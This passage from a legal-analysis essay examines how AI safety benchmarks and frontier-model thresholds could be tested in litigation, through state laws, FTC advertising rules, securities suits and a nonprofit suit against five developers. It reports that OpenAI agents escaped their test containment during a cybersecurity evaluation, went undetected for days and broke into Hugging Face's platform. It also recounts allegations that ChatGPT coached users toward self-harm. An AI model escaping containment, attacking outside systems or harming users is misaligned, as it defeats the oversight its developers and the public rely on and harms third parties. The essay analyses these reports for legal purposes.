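Congress could make such suits easier. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because a statute entitled them to information they had not received. If Congress required agencies to publish their AI test results, a nonprofit could sue for missing results without having to predict an attack. That suit would get it the results but not a stricter cut-off.

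Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Diamond*, worried that the decision would reinforce a perception that "moneyed interests" get relief more easily than ordinary citizens. Kavanaugh defends it by arguing that standing depends on who bears the effects of a rule, and that a fuel producer's lost sales are easier to predict than a doctor's future patients. He is probably right about the evidence. But if restricted developers can sue and the public usually can't, an agency has good reason to explain every restriction carefully and to put much less effort into explaining why it cleared a model.

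### The frontier laws of three states

A state attorney general who enforces a statute against a developer does not have to predict an attack either. California, New York and Illinois have authorized their attorneys general to enforce their laws on the most advanced AI models.

None of the three state laws sets a cut-off score. California requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, the developer must summarise its assessments of that risk, give the results and describe the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires much the same, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law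 as substantially modelled on the other two.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Materially false or misleading safety statements | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception | Prohibited | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
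| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private suits | No express bar | Expressly barred | Expressly barred |

The ban on misleading statements is the provision most likely to bring a test before a judge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois version covers statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. Suppose the developer in the running example has promised extra safeguards once its model scores 60% on a benchmark. It runs the benchmark five times, gets 58%, 61%, 62%, 61% and 63%, and publishes only the 58%. An attorney general could call that misleading without proving that the model was dangerous or that the benchmark was any good.

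A bad test is harder to sue over if the developer reports it honestly. If every run scored 58% but the tasks had little to do with hacking, the published number would be true. The attorney general would have to challenge the conclusion the developer drew from it, such as a statement that the model posed no serious cyber risk. The developer would then rely on the good-faith exception, and what it knew about the test would matter a great deal. Disclosing a test's weaknesses, as OpenAI did for several of its biology tests, helps protect the developer.

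Illinois also requires an audit by someone with expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the required standard as "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and says that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. AI evaluators have few such standards, although accountants have had them for decades. The audit mainly covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and has working internal controls, so a developer could follow its framework fully, pass the audit and still rely on a benchmark with poor construct validity.

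The penalties are small for these companies. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer could lose more from damage to its reputation or from the use of an official finding in other lawsuits.

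No attorney general appears to have brought an enforcement action under any of the three laws, and two are not yet in force. The closest thing to a test case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity but had not applied some safeguards that, in the group's view, its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that "proxy" evaluations and its own experts' judgement showed it could not. A court would have had to interpret the framework and then decide how much weight to give an indirect test.

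The Midas Project could not seek penalties itself. But Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law, unlike the other two, does not expressly bar private suits, and that employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can sue. California's Unfair Competition Law sometimes lets private plaintiffs base a claim on the breach of a statute that gives them no right to sue. A nonprofit might therefore use it to seek an injunction against misleading safety statements, though a judge could well find that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

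### Advertising that cites a test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand a developer's evidence more directly. Since a 1972 decision about a sunburn remedy, it has required advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore win without showing that the claim is false. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of the research and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that says tests prove a claim must have tests that prove it.

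The FTC's 2025 case against Workado is close to a ruling on construct validity, though the parties settled. Workado advertised its software as 98% accurate at detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC, the model was trained to classify only academic writing, and independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The company agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. A developer that advertised its model as refusing 99% of hacking requests could face a similar complaint if it had tested only single requests in English.

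The doctrine less clearly covers a figure buried in a long system card than a claim on a sales page, because the FTC must show that the claim would matter to buyers. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so a competitor or customer with the same complaint must sue under another law.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. On October 14, 2026, it sent them formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. The FTC has not announced any charges. Reports so far don't show whether it is asking about particular benchmark scores,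 but it could use its demands to obtain evidence that no system card mentions, such as repeated runs of a test and internal doubts about it.

### Investors

No shareholder appears to have sued over an AI evaluation score, but existing securities law provides grounds to do so. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a misleading registration statement can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For other statements, investors usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their losses.

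Many safety statements are opinions, such as "we believe this model is below our High threshold". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Four unpublished test runs that scored above the threshold would be such facts. An undisclosed margin of error is a weaker basis for a suit if any statistician could calculate it from the published score.

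Companies list risks at length to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, but other plaintiffs can cite those disclosures. In its amended registration statement of November 10, 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Two days later, four nonprofits cited that warning in the first pages of a complaint against the company (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

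### People who say a model harmed them

Injured users can sue without a special AI statute. They can argue that a model was defectively designed, or that its maker was negligent or failed to warn them, and they have an injury that any court recognises. The likely obstacle is proving that the model caused it.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide challenge a safety test as part of their case. They allege that GPT-4o scored 100% when OpenAI tested how it handled requests for self-harm instructions one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used longer conversations, which are closer to how people use the product. Their son had talked to ChatGPT for months. If those figures are right, the parents have the sort of evidence that won *Columbia Falls*, a measurement under realistic conditions that contradicts the official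 test, and it comes from the defendant. They still have to show that a better test would have led OpenAI to change the product and that the change would have made a difference.

States have filed similar suits under consumer-protection and other laws. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Florida's suit of June 2026, which accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

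That last request could turn a company's own threshold into a legal one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November. If a judge granted the order, the states would presumably cite that rating as proof that the order applied to the model, and OpenAI might then argue that its own tests overstate the model's abilities.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems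 from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- AI systems that recursively improve themselves;
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the release of systems that hack other people's computers;
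- the release of systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits argue that this conduct is also a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or enjoyment of property. California courts have applied that idea to products. In 2017 a state appeals court held three paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The new complaint quotes executives' warnings throughout to show that the AI companies also knew of the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. But lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas most of the harm the nonprofits fear is in the future.

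The nonprofits would have had a poor chance in federal court after *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the injury they claim is having diverted resources from other planned work. California's standard is easier to meet. Its Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court held that staff time could count. The association's employees had spent at least 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy that they thought harmed patients. An organisation can't count the cost of the lawsuit itself, so the AI companies will want to know whether the nonprofits diverted their staff before deciding to sue. If the companies moved the case to federal court and the nonprofits lacked standing there, the federal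 judge would normally have to send it back to state court.

The nonprofits use the companies' evaluations as evidence rather than challenging them, including one that went badly wrong. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not discover this for days. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, adds that the agents were undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation, that the victim was the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Because the agents attacked a real company, the usual objection that a test is artificial does not apply. The incident is good evidence that a developer lost control of its models once,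 but much weaker evidence about human extinction. Hetzscholdt also fairly objects that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it.

If the nonprofits won, the judge would also need a threshold test, because the order depends on whether a new system is "more capable" than an old one. Suppose the old model completes 124 of the 200 hacking tasks and the new one completes 128. The difference is two percentage points with a standard error of nearly five, so the result wouldn't show which is better at hacking. The new model might also be better at mathematics and worse at biology. The developer and the nonprofits would have reasons to choose different benchmarks, and the judge would have to pick one, set a margin and keep up with new models every few weeks.

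That difficulty gives the companies a strong argument. California judges can refuse this kind of order when it would make them regulate a complicated industry, a job they often think belongs to the legislature or an agency. The nonprofits answer that no agency is doing it. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during evaluations, would be easier to justify and enforce. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

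A separate suit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report cited by Bot Mutiny. If a court accepted that theory, developers would have reason to be careful about agreeing on common thresholds, even good ones.

### Why a developer might not sue

A restricted developer has the best claim to standing and knows its model's scores in the most detail, but it may prefer not to challenge the benchmark.

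A developer that challenges a benchmark in court may be using the same benchmark itself. If an agency restricted a model because of one of the biology tests in OpenAI's Astra card and OpenAI called that test meaningless in court, a plaintiff in another case could ask why the company had published the result in a safety report. Under Kane's approach, OpenAI could answer that a test can be good enough to justify a voluntary precaution but not good enough to justify a ban. A judge should accept that distinction, but a journalist or a juror may be less willing to, so the developer would be wise to explain it in the card before any dispute starts.

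Suing can also force a developer to reveal more than it wants to. To prove that the agency's 62% was a fluke, the developer would probably have to submit its own reruns and transcripts, which would interest the FTC, state attorneys general and injured users. If the reruns averaged 64%, the developer would be better off not suing.

Leading developers have also supported outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timetable or sanction. Rules like these are easier for large companies to meet than for small ones. A company that supported them would look inconsistent if it argued that nobody can measure dangerous capabilities, though it could still argue that a particular agency had measured them badly.

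A developer may hesitate to sue an agency because it may need the same government for contracts, export licences and advance warning of security threats. Its model may also be out of date before a judge rules, and negotiation often gets it back on the market sooner. The June directive against Anthropic ended after 18 days without a court ruling. OpenAI's response to Florida's request was also cooperative. A spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A developer has less reason to negotiate when it has little left to lose from the relationship, and Anthropic did sue the Department of War once the government had cut it off.

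The most likely challenger to a benchmark may therefore be a company outside the leading group. A smaller or foreign developer with one restricted model, no government contracts and no published safety framework could call the test worthless without contradicting itself. A foreign developer might, however, face a national-security defence. After *R.J. Reynolds*, a reseller could also bring the challenge, and the leading developers could support the reseller with a friend-of-the-court brief or leave the argument to their trade association.
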